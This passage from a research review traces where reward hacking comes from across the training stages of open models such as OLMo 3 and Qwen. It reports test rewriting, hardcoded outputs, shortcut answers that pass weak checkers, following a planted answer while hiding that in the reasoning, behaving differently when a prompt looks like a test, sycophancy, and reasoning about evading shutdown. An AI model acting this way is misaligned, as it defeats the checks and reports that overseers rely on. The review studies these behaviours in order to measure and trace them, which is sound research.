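| Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO | RL only | RL can raise the rate without SFT |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | SFT, RL or the two together raised the rate |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Qwen's general post-training | Exploits can become more common without training specialised for reasoning |

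These models share the same pretraining, so a difference between them can't come from pretraining text alone. The text could still matter if one kind of training brings out knowledge from it that another doesn't.

If R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B exploited graders often and the two RL-only models rarely did, SFT would be the most likely source. RL could still have contributed, since R1 could have learned its hacks in its own RL before DeepSeek collected its responses for SFT. If the RL-only models had high rates and the other two did not, the SFT examples could not be responsible.

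If only QwQ-32B had a high rate of hardcoding, its coding RL would be a possible cause. According to Qwen's post about the model, RL began with maths and coding tasks, and a server ran each program against predefined test cases. QwQ-32B could therefore have earned reward by hardcoding, and OLMo 3 could have picked up the habit from the SFT examples that QwQ-32B wrote. A model trained only on maths answers has no such opportunity, so a low rate of hardcoding in that model would be weak evidence about RL on code. The exploit tests should therefore include flawed maths graders as well as flawed coding ones.

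The models differ in data, algorithms, prompt formats and amount of training, so comparing their exploit rates can't precisely estimate RL's effect. Having two RL-only models helps a little, because an exploit that appears in both despite different training recipes is less likely to be an accident of one run. Researchers also need to check each model's starting point. Using QwQ-32B-Preview by mistake, for example, would mix the effects of Qwen's instruction tuning with those of the later reasoning training.

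### Random rewards can raise test scores

Qwen's hidden pretraining data creates a further problem: behaviour can change during RL even if the reward carries no information about it. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO while replacing the usual reward for a correct answer with less informative or even misleading ones. They then tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the work, gives the length of training as 150 steps. These are the gains that Shao and colleagues reported:

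| What earned reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the model gave most often | 27.1 |
| The correct answer, with only one training problem | 26.0 |
| An incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular: rewards were random | 21.4 |
| The required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. Random rewards should have no effect on average, because a bad response is as likely as a good one to score above the rest of its group.

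Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far an update can change a token's probability. The algorithm divides the token's new probability by its old one. Once this ratio passes 1 + ε, clipping blocks updates that would raise the probability further but still allows updates that lower it.

If ε is 0.2, a token with an old probability of 0.05 reaches the clipping limit at 0.06, while one with an old probability of 0.9 would reach it only at 1.08, which is impossible. Clipping therefore limits increases for rare tokens more than for common ones, and random updates can strengthen behaviors the model already has.

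One such habit was reasoning about a problem by writing Python code without running it. Qwen2.5-Math did this in 65% of responses before RL and in more than 90% after RL with spurious rewards. The habit came from earlier training and became more common even though the reward didn't favour it, but a researcher who saw only these two figures might conclude that RL had rewarded the use of code.

The same rewards often failed to improve Llama 3 or OLMo 2 models, so *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing RL methods on more than one model family. OLMo 3's scores also stayed flat or fell when its developers trained it with random rewards.

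### Had Qwen seen the test?

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offered the simpler explanation that Qwen had memorised much of the test. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, and its continuations contained the correct answer for 53.6%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a version of LiveMathBench released after Qwen2.5, neither model completed any problem exactly.

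Wu and colleagues then generated long arithmetic problems that could not have been in the pretraining data. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, while rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse.

They conclude that contamination (test material in the training data), rather than strong maths ability, explains the gains from spurious rewards. The evidence for memorisation is convincing, but the arithmetic test doesn't fully exclude other explanations. Calculating a long expression takes different skills from solving a competition problem, so a reasoning habit that helps with one may not help with the other.

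Part of the gain may come from the prompt format rather than from maths. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's chat format sharply lowered the base model's score, and that much of the apparent improvement from RL only restored the score it had without that format. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the team behind the original experiment, reports that an irrelevant prompt, without any training, raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% compared with Qwen's default prompt. This is another reason to measure exploit rates in more than one prompt format.

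*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that contamination doesn't fully explain the gains from spurious rewards. Its training datasets aren't among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math, so its authors believe the model had not seen them. That is reasonable evidence, although the model could still have seen copies of the same problems elsewhere on the web. The paper finds that clipping under random rewards makes a model's output less varied, but that reducing variety is not enough by itself to improve performance. It also proposes a mathematical model of how spurious rewards could help without contamination.

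The dispute is unresolved. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty graders, compares three explanations: clipping, contamination and the strength of the starting model. Supporters of the third explanation argue that the clipping effect is too small to matter and that some non-Qwen models also improve. The review notes that the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which trained OLMo 2 checkpoints with random rewards, found that the result depends on both the starting model and the prompt.

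### What this means for claims about reward hacking

If hacking becomes more common while a Qwen model trains against a flawed grader, a researcher can test whether the grader's reward caused the increase by repeating the run with random rewards and the same prompts, number of steps and clipping settings. On MATH-500, correct rewards raised accuracy only 7.7 points more than random rewards did. Subtracting the rise in exploit rate under random rewards from the rise under the flawed grader would show how much of the increase depends on what the grader rewards.

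The random-reward control matters most for exploits that the starting model already uses often. If the clipping explanation is right, random rewards should strengthen common habits and do little for rare ones. They would be unlikely to raise a hack from one rollout in 2,000 to half of all rollouts, but they could explain a rise from 65% to 90%, as they did for code.

Contamination can also hide hacks. If the model memorised the hidden tests during pretraining, it can hardcode their expected outputs too, and the program will pass both the visible and hidden tests. Researchers can reduce this risk by writing new test cases after the model's release. They can also check for memorisation by giving the model part of a known test file and seeing whether it completes the rest, as Wu and colleagues did with maths problems.

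Results from one family may not apply to another. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B resisted reward hacking even after researchers had primed it to hack, unlike Qwen models of similar size. Without the pretraining data, it is hard to tell whether Qwen had been trained on more examples of the exploit, was better at carrying it out, or differed in some other way.

Ettinger and colleagues say they released OLMo 3's RL-Zero models partly because the leading open studies of RLVR start from models with undisclosed pretraining or midtraining data. A researcher can search OLMo 3's pretraining and midtraining data for the exploit as well as for the test problems.

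### Choosing models from before RLVR

*From Rebound to Remedy* uses Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to keep earlier RL from confounding its results. It describes the two models as belonging to the last generation before RLVR became a standard part of post-training.

The paper argues that this choice ensures that any hacking emerges from the experiment's own training, but its results don't fully support that. In many rollouts, the models tried to rewrite the test function from the first step, before RL could have taught them to. Most of these early attempts failed because the models wrote tests that their own solutions couldn't pass, so some may reflect a habit of writing tests rather than an attempt to cheat. Either way, the behaviour came from earlier training. Even if neither model had been through RLVR, the source could be pretraining text, SFT examples or preference data.

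The experimenters also used Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B to check whether their findings held for models that had already been through RL. Both models learned to hack in the experiment, but the Qwen team had distilled them from larger models, so the results don't show how a model's own history of RL affects later hacking. QwQ-32B would be a better choice, although training it would cost much more.

### gpt-oss and MiMo-7B

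OpenAI released its gpt-oss models only after post-training. Outsiders can measure how often the models exploit graders and can train the models further, as EleutherAI did with the 20B version. But without a base model, they can't measure the exploit rate before post-training, so they can't tell whether OpenAI's SFT or RL raised or lowered it. Fine-tuning gpt-oss to behave like a base model wouldn't solve this, because the new model would still carry the effects of the earlier training.

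MiMo-7B, from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, is much more useful for this purpose. Xiaomi released four versions: the base model, an SFT model, an RL-Zero model trained from the base, and a final model trained with RL from the SFT version. Researchers can therefore measure the effect of RL both with and without SFT. If r is a model's exploit rate, the interaction between SFT and RL is

(r_final − r_SFT) − (r_RL-Zero − r_base).

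A large positive result would suggest that SFT prepares the model to learn exploits during RL. It would not show whether the SFT examples contained hacks or only taught the model to write working programs. Answering that would require Xiaomi's SFT data or a new SFT run on clean examples.

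## What has been measured across the OLMo 3 checkpoints?

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest count of grader exploitation in released OLMo 3 models. It found none in the original 7B and 32B Think models and a small amount in OLMo 3.1, which had three more weeks of RL. It tested only finished OLMo models, so the count doesn't cover the SFT and DPO stages. Other researchers have tested checkpoints from every stage, but for related behaviours, such as following a planted answer or agreeing with a mistaken user. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), which gives models coding tasks that they can pass only by cheating, and *Reward Hacking Benchmark* mainly test frontier models, and neither appears to have public results for OLMo's stage checkpoints.

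### Shortcuts in logic puzzles

Each puzzle from Helff and colleagues describes some trains and their cars and labels every train eastbound or westbound. The model is supposed to give a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". It can instead list the label of each train, such as "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound", and a checker that only compares labels will accept the list.

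The researchers' stricter checker renames the trains and cars, keeps their colours and other properties, and tests the same answer again. Renaming breaks an answer that only lists names but doesn't affect a real rule, so an answer that passes the first check and fails the second counts as a shortcut. This matches the definition of a hack as a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The method needs no judge, so it avoids most of the labelling errors that affect other exploit counts.

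Every model made one attempt at each of 1,000 puzzles, with 250 at each level of difficulty. The 7B model solved 30% of the easiest puzzles and very few of the others, and it never used a shortcut. The table compares the two 32B models.

| Difficulty | OLMo 3: solved with a real rule | OLMo 3.1: solved with a real rule | OLMo 3: shortcuts | OLMo 3.1: shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 99% | 81% | 0 | 2 |
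| Easy | 68% | 60% | 0 | 1 |
| Medium | 11% | 11% | 0 | 3 |
| Hard | 2% | 2% | 0 | 7 |

Thirteen shortcuts in 1,000 attempts is a low rate, but the difference between the models is unlikely to be chance. If both models had the same underlying rate, all 13 would come from the later model about once in 8,000 times. On the hard puzzles, OLMo 3.1 produced seven shortcuts and about five real rules, so more than half of the answers the first checker accepted were hacks.

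Helff and colleagues conclude that longer RL led the model to discover the shortcuts and reinforced them. This is plausible because the two models share their base, SFT and DPO stages. Ten of the 13 shortcuts were on medium and hard puzzles, where both models found real rules equally often, so a loss of ability doesn't explain most of them. But OLMo 3.1 solved 18 percentage points fewer of the basic puzzles, and its two shortcuts there account for less than one point of that gap. The extra training also changed how the model handles these puzzles in some other way, and the shortcuts could be a side effect of that.

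Helff and colleagues describe shortcuts as systematic in models trained with RLVR, but only one of the three OLMo models they tested produced any. The Ministral reasoning models, which they class as trained without RLVR, produced none, but only about half of those models' answers were valid syntax, which weakens them as a comparison group. The researchers also induced shortcuts by training the 7B DPO checkpoint against the weaker checker. This shows that RL can teach the behaviour, but OLMo 3.1 may have learned it differently, since its RL covered maths, code, instruction following and chat.

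The Think models have public checkpoints from within RL, and other researchers have used ten from the 32B run and 13 from the 7B run. Helff and colleagues list a cost of about $9 for running the 1,000 puzzles on OLMo 3 32B. Even at several times that price, a small group could afford to test the SFT and DPO checkpoints and the ten RL checkpoints from the 32B run to see whether the rate rises gradually or only late.

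*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) looks for hacking in OLMo 3's instruction following, where a response can earn reward without answering the request. It compares DPO and RLVR checkpoints on IFBench by calculating the probability of each response under the DPO checkpoint, given the request alone. A response that meets every constraint but has a very low probability could be a hack. People also need to read the responses, because the DPO checkpoint will tend to assign higher probability to its own responses than to those of any model with a different style, whether or not they are hacks.

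### Following a planted answer

Of the behaviours researchers have measured at all four main stages, following a planted answer is the closest to exploiting a grader. In a research fellowship project, Dhoot added metadata to the prompt that listed a wrong option as the answer, then counted how often the model chose that option.

A model that works out the right answer and then gives the planted one seems to be choosing its answer to satisfy a grader, though some models may just have treated the metadata as correct. Giving the planted answer resembles the leakage category in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, where models copy answers from a metadata file.

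Dhoot used 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. He kept only questions that the base model got right at least twice in four attempts without the hint. He then ran 20 rollouts per question at each checkpoint, or 2,000 per stage, and used Gemini 3 Flash to judge them.

The base model followed the hint in about one rollout in ten. The rate nearly doubled after SFT, fell slightly after DPO, and was lowest after RLVR. In about half of the SFT rollouts that Dhoot examined, the model derived the correct answer, pointed out that the metadata disagreed, and then followed the hint anyway. RLVR seems to have made OLMo 3 less likely to do this, the opposite of what we would expect if RL simply taught models to cheat.

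Greater skill could explain part of the fall. A model that is sure of its answer has less reason to defer to a hint, and later checkpoints are generally more capable. Dhoot's screening shows that the base model could answer the questions, but it doesn't show how much more reliably the later models answered them. Comparing the rates where models are equally accurate without the hint would help separate confidence from willingness to use the leaked answer.

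He also measured concealment, the share of hint-following rollouts whose reasoning hid the hint's influence. It was 43% after SFT, rose above 50% after DPO, and changed little after RLVR. After DPO, the model more often altered a step of arithmetic or reinterpreted the question so that the planted answer appeared to follow. The base model had the highest concealment rate, but mostly because of the format of its outputs. In 85% of its rollouts counted as concealing, the text ran on for thousands of characters, often repeating the question and never engaging with the metadata. The rest had an empty chain of thought or gave the answer before the reasoning.

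The concealment rates are based on far fewer than 2,000 rollouts. If the final model followed the hint in fewer than one rollout in ten, fewer than 200 rollouts were left to check, and many of them probably came from the same few questions. The rise in concealment between SFT and DPO and the peak in hint-following after SFT both appeared again in a smaller test on 60 questions from GPQA, another multiple-choice set. That test is better evidence for the direction of the two changes than for their size.

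Dhoot also made each model answer immediately, without reasoning. Allowing the model to reason lowered the rate by 11 percentage points after SFT and 13 after RLVR, but raised it by two after DPO. His table labels these figures as changes in unfaithfulness, but they presumably refer to hint-following, since an answer without reasoning can't contain unfaithful reasoning. He interprets the DPO result as a sign that the model uses its reasoning to justify the hint. The transcripts give some support to this, but the two-point increase was not statistically significant.

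### Mentioning the test

A model's chain of thought sometimes includes a remark that the prompt may be a test, which researchers call verbalised evaluation awareness. A study by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute found nearly twice as much of it in OLMo 3.1 as in OLMo 3. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) then followed it through the 32B Think model's training.

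*Tracing Eval Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* used 444 prompts from five safety benchmarks, most of them harmful requests or attempts to get around a model's safeguards, with eight rollouts per prompt at each checkpoint. GPT-5 mini flagged any chain of thought that explicitly considered whether it was part of an evaluation. A reply under the post confirms that GPT-5 mini scored every stage, so a change of judge can't explain the differences between stages.

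The rate at which chains of thought mentioned a test was very low throughout pretraining, and was about 1.2% at the last of five pretraining checkpoints. The share of rollouts that followed the reasoning format rose from zero at the start to 68% at that checkpoint. Bharadwaj and Kirk therefore calculated the rate twice, once over all rollouts and once over those with a readable chain of thought.

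The rate was already high at the SFT checkpoints and fell slightly as SFT continued. It dropped sharply after DPO, then rose again across ten RLVR checkpoints between steps 50 and 2,300. During RLVR, it increased by a factor of about 1.5 on average across the five benchmarks. On Fortress, whose prompts are longer and more realistic, the rate started lower and at least roughly doubled.

OLMo 3 probably learned to mention tests by imitating DeepSeek R1's responses in the SFT data, which would explain the first increase. Bharadwaj and Kirk checked the responses to 6,735 safety prompts that appeared in both the SFT and the DPO data. Of the SFT responses, all written by R1, 21% mentioned a test, compared with 8% of the preferred DPO responses, written by Qwen3 32B, and 1.6% of the rejected ones, written by Qwen3 0.6B. This evidence is weaker because the datasets they name are those for the 7B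 model, while the checkpoints come from the 32B.

The fall in mentions of tests after DPO is harder to explain. The preferred responses mention tests more often than the rejected ones, so we would expect DPO to encourage the habit. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that the model learned to mention tests less because most preferred responses don't mention them. That would make sense if DPO worked by imitation, but it trains only on the contrast between the two responses, so it can make both less probable, along with habits they share. The many non-safety pairs might also have caused the fall by changing the model's general style of reasoning. Repeating DPO without the safety pairs would test this.

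Nobody outside the Allen Institute can yet trace the rise during RLVR in the same way, because the rollouts are not public. The checkpoints do show that the rate rose and fell from one to the next, at about the same times on all five benchmarks. Sampling noise would affect each benchmark separately, so the model itself probably fluctuated during RL. In a comparison of only two endpoints, either could be a temporary high or low.

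The effective sample is also smaller than the number of rollouts, because eight attempts at one prompt tend to resemble each other. A checkpoint produced 3,552 rollouts in total, but Bharadwaj and Kirk estimate an effective sample of about 200 for each point on the benchmark curves. At a true rate of 10%, the margin of error is roughly four percentage points either way, which is small enough to detect the large changes between stages but not most of the small ones within them.

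These prompts contained no grader to exploit, so the finding that models talk about tests matters more for how researchers measure hacking than as evidence of hacking. The earlier study found that rollouts mentioning a test refused harmful requests between 3 and 18 percentage points more often than other rollouts. To control for differences between prompts, Bharadwaj and Kirk compared rollouts on the same Fortress question. They found that the gap in refusals varied widely between checkpoints but broadly increased during RLVR. If a later checkpoint also cheats less when its reasoning mentions a test, a comparison of training stages would underestimate its exploit rate in ordinary use.

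### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. It can resemble reward hacking if a model learns it from judges who prefer agreement. Several groups have tracked it through OLMo 3's training and disagree about which stage causes it.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tested the 7B Instruct model after SFT, DPO and RLVR. The rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO and stayed about the same through RLVR. To find the cause, the researchers repeated DPO separately on the two main kinds of preference pair: those judged by a GPT model, and those pairing a strong model's response with a weak model's.

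How sycophantic the trained model became could be predicted from the logarithm of the preferred model's sycophancy rate divided by the rejected model's. This fits DPO, which relies on contrast. If the two source models are equally sycophantic, the logarithm is 0, so training should not push sycophancy up or down. The preference data can be neutral, as the paper's title indicates. If the preferred model is more sycophantic in general, its responses may carry traces of that tendency even on topics where nobody has an opinion to agree with.

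Searches of the data support this account. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) searched OLMo 3's DPO pairs for sycophancy, using language-model judges and probes (detectors trained on a model's internal activations), and found very little. Removing 30,000 pairs chosen by one of the probes reduced the trained model's sycophancy only slightly compared with the baselines.

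*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) questions whether preference training (DPO) is the main cause of sycophancy. It measured how far each response in the Instruct preference data points along a direction in the 7B model's activations that represents sycophancy. Preferred responses scored only 0.020 higher than rejected ones on average, with a 95% interval of 0.015 to 0.026. The 7B model was also trained on about 17 times as many SFT examples as preference examples, counting repeated passes. The small average difference doesn't rule out DPO as the main cause, however, because thousands of small updates in the same direction can add up.

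*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) reports the largest change in sycophancy early in midtraining, when instructions and responses entered the training data. Its main measure of yielding to the user rose from 0.24 at the end of OLMo 3 7B's pretraining to 0.59 after 2,000 steps of midtraining. Post-training then changed the model's tendency to give in when challenged by about 0.15 or less, lowering it in the Instruct branch and raising it in the Think branch.

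These results may be compatible. Agreeing with a stated opinion is a different behaviour from dropping an answer under challenge, and a model could do more of one and less of the other. The choice of starting checkpoint could also explain part of the disagreement. A comparison that begins at SFT can't detect a change during midtraining, so DPO may appear to have created a tendency that it only restored or strengthened.

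The wording of the test matters as well. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), which covers the post-training stages of OLMo 2 7B and Tülu 3 8B, could show how much. It uses 81 prompts for each question, one with the question alone and 80 that combine 40 ways of suggesting an answer with two different options. A model that adopts any suggestion should follow it in most of these prompts, while one that reacts to a particular phrase should do so in only a few.

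If training on preference pairs can make a model more sycophantic even when the pairs contain no clear examples of sycophancy, the same might be true of exploiting graders. Finding no hacks in OLMo 3's DPO data would then be weak evidence that DPO had no effect on reward hacking. A researcher would also need to measure how often the two source models hack.

### Tracing a behaviour to its preference pairs

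Some behaviours can be traced to the training data. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) describes one such behaviour in OLMo 2 7B. After DPO, the model sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added a harmless instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. It still refused the same request without the addition, and the SFT checkpoint almost always refused both versions.

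The researchers were not looking for this behaviour in advance. They took prompts from real users and recorded how the SFT and DPO checkpoints answered each one. They then fed both answers to the SFT checkpoint and subtracted the average activations of the old answer from those of the new one. The result is a vector that represents the change in behaviour:

v_behaviour = a(new answer) − a(old answer).

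For each preference pair, they calculated a similar vector:

v_pair = a(accepted response) − a(rejected response).

If the two vectors point in nearly the same direction, training on that pair pushes the model towards the new behaviour. Xiao and Aranguri grouped prompts and pairs by this similarity and read through the groups. One group contained harmful prompts with detailed instructions, matched with preference pairs in which the accepted response complied and the rejected one refused.

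The OLMo 2 developers built these pairs automatically. For each prompt, they collected responses from a pool of 20 language models and had GPT-4o score them against a rubric. They used the highest-scoring response as the accepted one and picked the rejected one at random from the rest. A judge that gives credit for following instructions could score a harmful answer of the right length above a refusal. The model would then have learned the judge's mistake, which makes this the closest documented case in an OLMo model to reward hacking that starts in preference training.

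To test the link, Xiao and Aranguri changed 30,000 of the 378,341 pairs and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint. They evaluated the results on 120 prompts that each combined a harmful request with a harmless instruction, using 100 responses per prompt. Removing the highest-ranked pairs reduced the rate of harmful responses to 2.9%, and swapping the accepted and rejected responses reduced it to 1.7%. These are reductions of about 62% and 78%, so the original rate was between 7% and 8%.

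This is better evidence of cause than a stage comparison alone, because the retrained models differ only in the chosen pairs. Some harmful compliance remained after the swap, so either the ranking missed some of the responsible pairs or the behaviour has other causes too. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30, compared with an estimated $500 to have a language model read it. Researchers could use the same method for hardcoding or another exploit if they had enough examples of the behaviour to build the vector.

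Removing 30,000 pairs worked far better here than for sycophancy in OLMo 3. The models and probes differ, but the contrast suggests that a behaviour is easier to remove when it comes from a set of mislabelled pairs than when it comes from a slight, general difference between two source models.

### Instrumental reasoning

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue some of the same means, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested whether RL makes models reason this way more often. The authors gave 16 checkpoints of the 7B Think model the same 76 tasks from InstrumentalEval, a benchmark with topics such as evading shutdown, hacking computer systems and hiding unwanted behaviour. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 1, and responses that scored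 at least 0.5 counted as instrumental.

| Checkpoint | Instrumental responses | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| DPO | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| RLVR, step 175 | 34.2% | 23.7–44.7% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| RLVR, step 275 | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| RLVR, step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| RLVR, step 1,375 | 17.1% | 9.2–25.0% |
| RLVR, final | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

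The decline in the second half of RLVR is the best-supported part of this curve. The number of instrumental responses fell from 29 after DPO to 9 at the end, dropping at each of the last six checkpoints. The increase from SFT to DPO is less certain. Eighteen tasks changed to instrumental and eight changed the other way, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

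The peak at step 200 may be due to chance. The count there is nine responses higher than at step 175 and six higher than at step 275, and with 76 tasks, each checkpoint's rate has a standard error of nearly six percentage points. Step 200 is also the highest of 14 RLVR results, and the highest of many noisy measurements is usually an overestimate. A plateau from DPO through early RLVR fits the curve at least as well as a peak.

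The judges' disagreement is a bigger problem. Alparslan and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash score the same responses, and at step 200 it agreed with GPT-4o on 55% of them. GPT-4o had marked 46% as instrumental, so a second judge guessing at random would have agreed between 46% and 54% of the time. Agreement at the final checkpoint was 88%, but GPT-4o marked only nine of the 76 responses there, so a second judge that marked none would also have agreed on 88%.

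Cutting off responses could also affect the result. Alparslan and colleagues stopped them at 1,024 tokens, although this model trained with responses of up to 32,000, so the judge may often have seen the start of the reasoning but not the answer. If the model's reasoning began differently later in RL, for instance with more restating of the task, the rate could fall without any change in its final answers.

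The fall from SFT to the final model is statistically significant in the researchers' tests, though the p-values in the abstract (0.015 and 0.03) differ from those in the body of the paper (0.009 and 0.02). The average score fell less sharply than the counts, from 0.303 to 0.224. A preliminary test of the 32B model also found a fall, from 35.5% after SFT to 22.4% after RLVR.

Alparslan and colleagues also checked whether the wording of the tasks explained the pattern. Of the 76 prompts, 41 used overtly harmful language. The difference between SFT and the final model stayed the same after they removed the part of the scores that varied with this wording.

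These measurements cover only what the model writes about invented situations, so they don't show that it has such goals. They are also weak evidence about grader exploits, which need no plan beyond the current task. OLMo 3.1's shortcuts could have appeared late in RL while this kind of reasoning became rarer.

### Unsafe answers across the branches

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey et al., 2026) covered more branches than the other studies. It tested 12 checkpoints at 7B: the base model, the SFT, DPO and RL versions of both Think and Instruct, and the five RL-Zero models. Each model gave one response to every prompt in two sets of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the final answer gave substantive help. The table shows the share of answers that Haiku judged unsafe.

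| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after RL | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after RL | 7.6% | 15.3% |

SFT produced most of the improvement in safety in both branches. DPO then raised the unsafe rate, and RL lowered it again on SORRY-Bench. The Think model was less safe than the Instruct model at each stage, but the two branches learned from different data, so the gap can't be attributed to reasoning training alone. Writing out reasoning may itself make a model less safe. When Latif and colleagues switched on the reasoning mode in four Qwen3 models, without changing any weights, the unsafe rate rose by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points.

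The RL-Zero results say more about rewards. Although all five models share a base, their unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench ranged from 10.3% to 55.7%:

| RL-Zero model | Unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|
| Instruction following | 10.3% |
| Mix of domains | 20.2% |
| Code | 25.7% |
| Maths | 35.1% |
| General chat | 55.7% |

The general chat model was less safe than the base model on both sets. The language model that judged its answers during RL may have rewarded it for complying with requests that a safe model would refuse. The rate for instruction following may be low because the model learned to meet its constraints with empty text, which would look safe because it gives no harmful help. Reading the model's answers would show whether this happened.

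The five models also trained on different prompts, and each comes from a single run, so the rewards may not account for the whole range. Still, the differences are large enough to suggest that the choice of grader can change behaviour on requests that the grader never scored. A tendency to exploit graders might also affect behaviour on such requests.

### Comparing the curves

The studies used different models and measures, so the rows below can be compared by direction but not by size.

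| Behaviour and model | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Relevance to reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts in logic puzzles, 32B Think | — | — | — | 0% at 750 steps; 1.3% at 2,300 | Direct |
| Following a planted answer, OLMo 3 | About 10% | Nearly double | Slightly lower | Lowest | Close: uses a leaked answer |
| Concealing the hint, OLMo 3 | Highest, mostly from format | 43% | Above 50% | Little change | Affects detection |
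| Mentioning a test, 32B Think | About 1.2% | High | Much lower | Up about 1.5 times | Affects measurement |
| Sycophantic agreement, 7B Instruct | — | Starting level | More than double | Little change | Indirect: may please a judge |
| Instrumental reasoning, 7B Think | — | 25.0% | 38.2% | Down to 11.8% | Weak |
| Unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench, 7B Think | 39.0% | 8.9% | Higher | 7.6% | Weak |

In most of the rows with several stages, the values both rise and fall. This is expected by default, because four unrelated numbers in random order rise or fall steadily only one time in 12, though several of the papers emphasise it. The individual changes are more informative, and the largest, such as the fall in unsafe answers after SFT, are well beyond sampling noise.

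DPO reduced mentions of tests and slightly reduced hint-following, but it increased sycophantic agreement and unsafe answers. RLVR made the shortcuts and mentions of tests more common, but it reduced hint-following and instrumental reasoning. These results contradict any general claim that one stage makes OLMo 3 better or worse behaved, and measuring the related behaviours is no substitute for counting grader exploits.

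Several behaviours changed most during SFT, but only the mentions of tests have been linked to particular SFT responses. The peak in hint-following may also come from imitation, since two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote much of the SFT data. To check this, a researcher could look for responses in which a teacher model defers to an answer in the prompt even though its own work contradicts that answer. Midtraining is at least as plausible a source of sycophancy as SFT.

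Each row of the table describes a single training run. This matters most for the 13 shortcut answers from OLMo 3.1, because they are the only direct sign of grader exploitation in the released OLMo 3 models that Helff and colleagues tested.

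## What happens when outsiders train on from a released checkpoint?

Outside researchers can also train a released checkpoint further. They usually take one from a known stage, make copies that differ in one respect, such as whether the SFT data contain hacks, and put every copy through the same RL in an environment with a known flaw. If one copy learns to exploit the flaw, another does not, and repeat runs give the same result, the difference between the copies is the cause. Comparing a developer's finished checkpoints can't show this, because each stage changes many things at once.

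These experiments show what can make a model hack, but they can't show what happened in the developer's own run, which used different graders, different prompts and a different amount of training.

### A few hacks in the SFT data

Khalifa and colleagues built an environment where the model can edit both the puzzle file and the test file. Each puzzle gives a few numbers and a target, and the model must write an arithmetic expression that uses each number once and equals the target. The proxy reward depends on the test as the model returns it, while the true reward checks the expression against the original puzzle. During RL, the model received the proxy reward and a reward for correct formatting. The researchers used the true reward only to measure hacking.

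The SFT examples came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which made about 16,000 attempts. The researchers kept the 15,599 that earned the proxy reward. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it couldn't find a solution, so about 1.2% of the kept examples (fewer than 200) were hacks.

The table shows what happened to eight models. A dash means the paper gives no final rate for that model in that condition.

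| Model | RL alone | SFT with 1.2% hacks, then RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Did not learn to hack | Above 96% |
| Qwen3-8B | Did not learn to hack | Above 96% |
| Qwen3-4B | Did not learn to hack | Below 20% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Did not learn to hack | Below 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Did not learn to hack | Near zero |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Did not learn to hack | — |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | About 60% | — |
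| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Learned to hack | — |

The six models that did not learn to hack under RL alone each produced more than 100,000 rollouts. An exploit with a steady rate of one in 10,000 should have appeared at least ten times, so either these models hacked less often than that or their hacks earned too little extra reward for training to make them common. The second explanation is plausible because most of these models were getting better at the puzzles, so a hack had less advantage over other attempts.

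After SFT, hacking rates were still close to zero, so a small evaluation at that point would probably have found nothing wrong. The susceptible models began to exploit the test within about 100 steps of RL. The highest rates were measured with the model always picking its most likely next token. With ordinary sampling, Qwen2.5-7B hacked in 85% of attempts.

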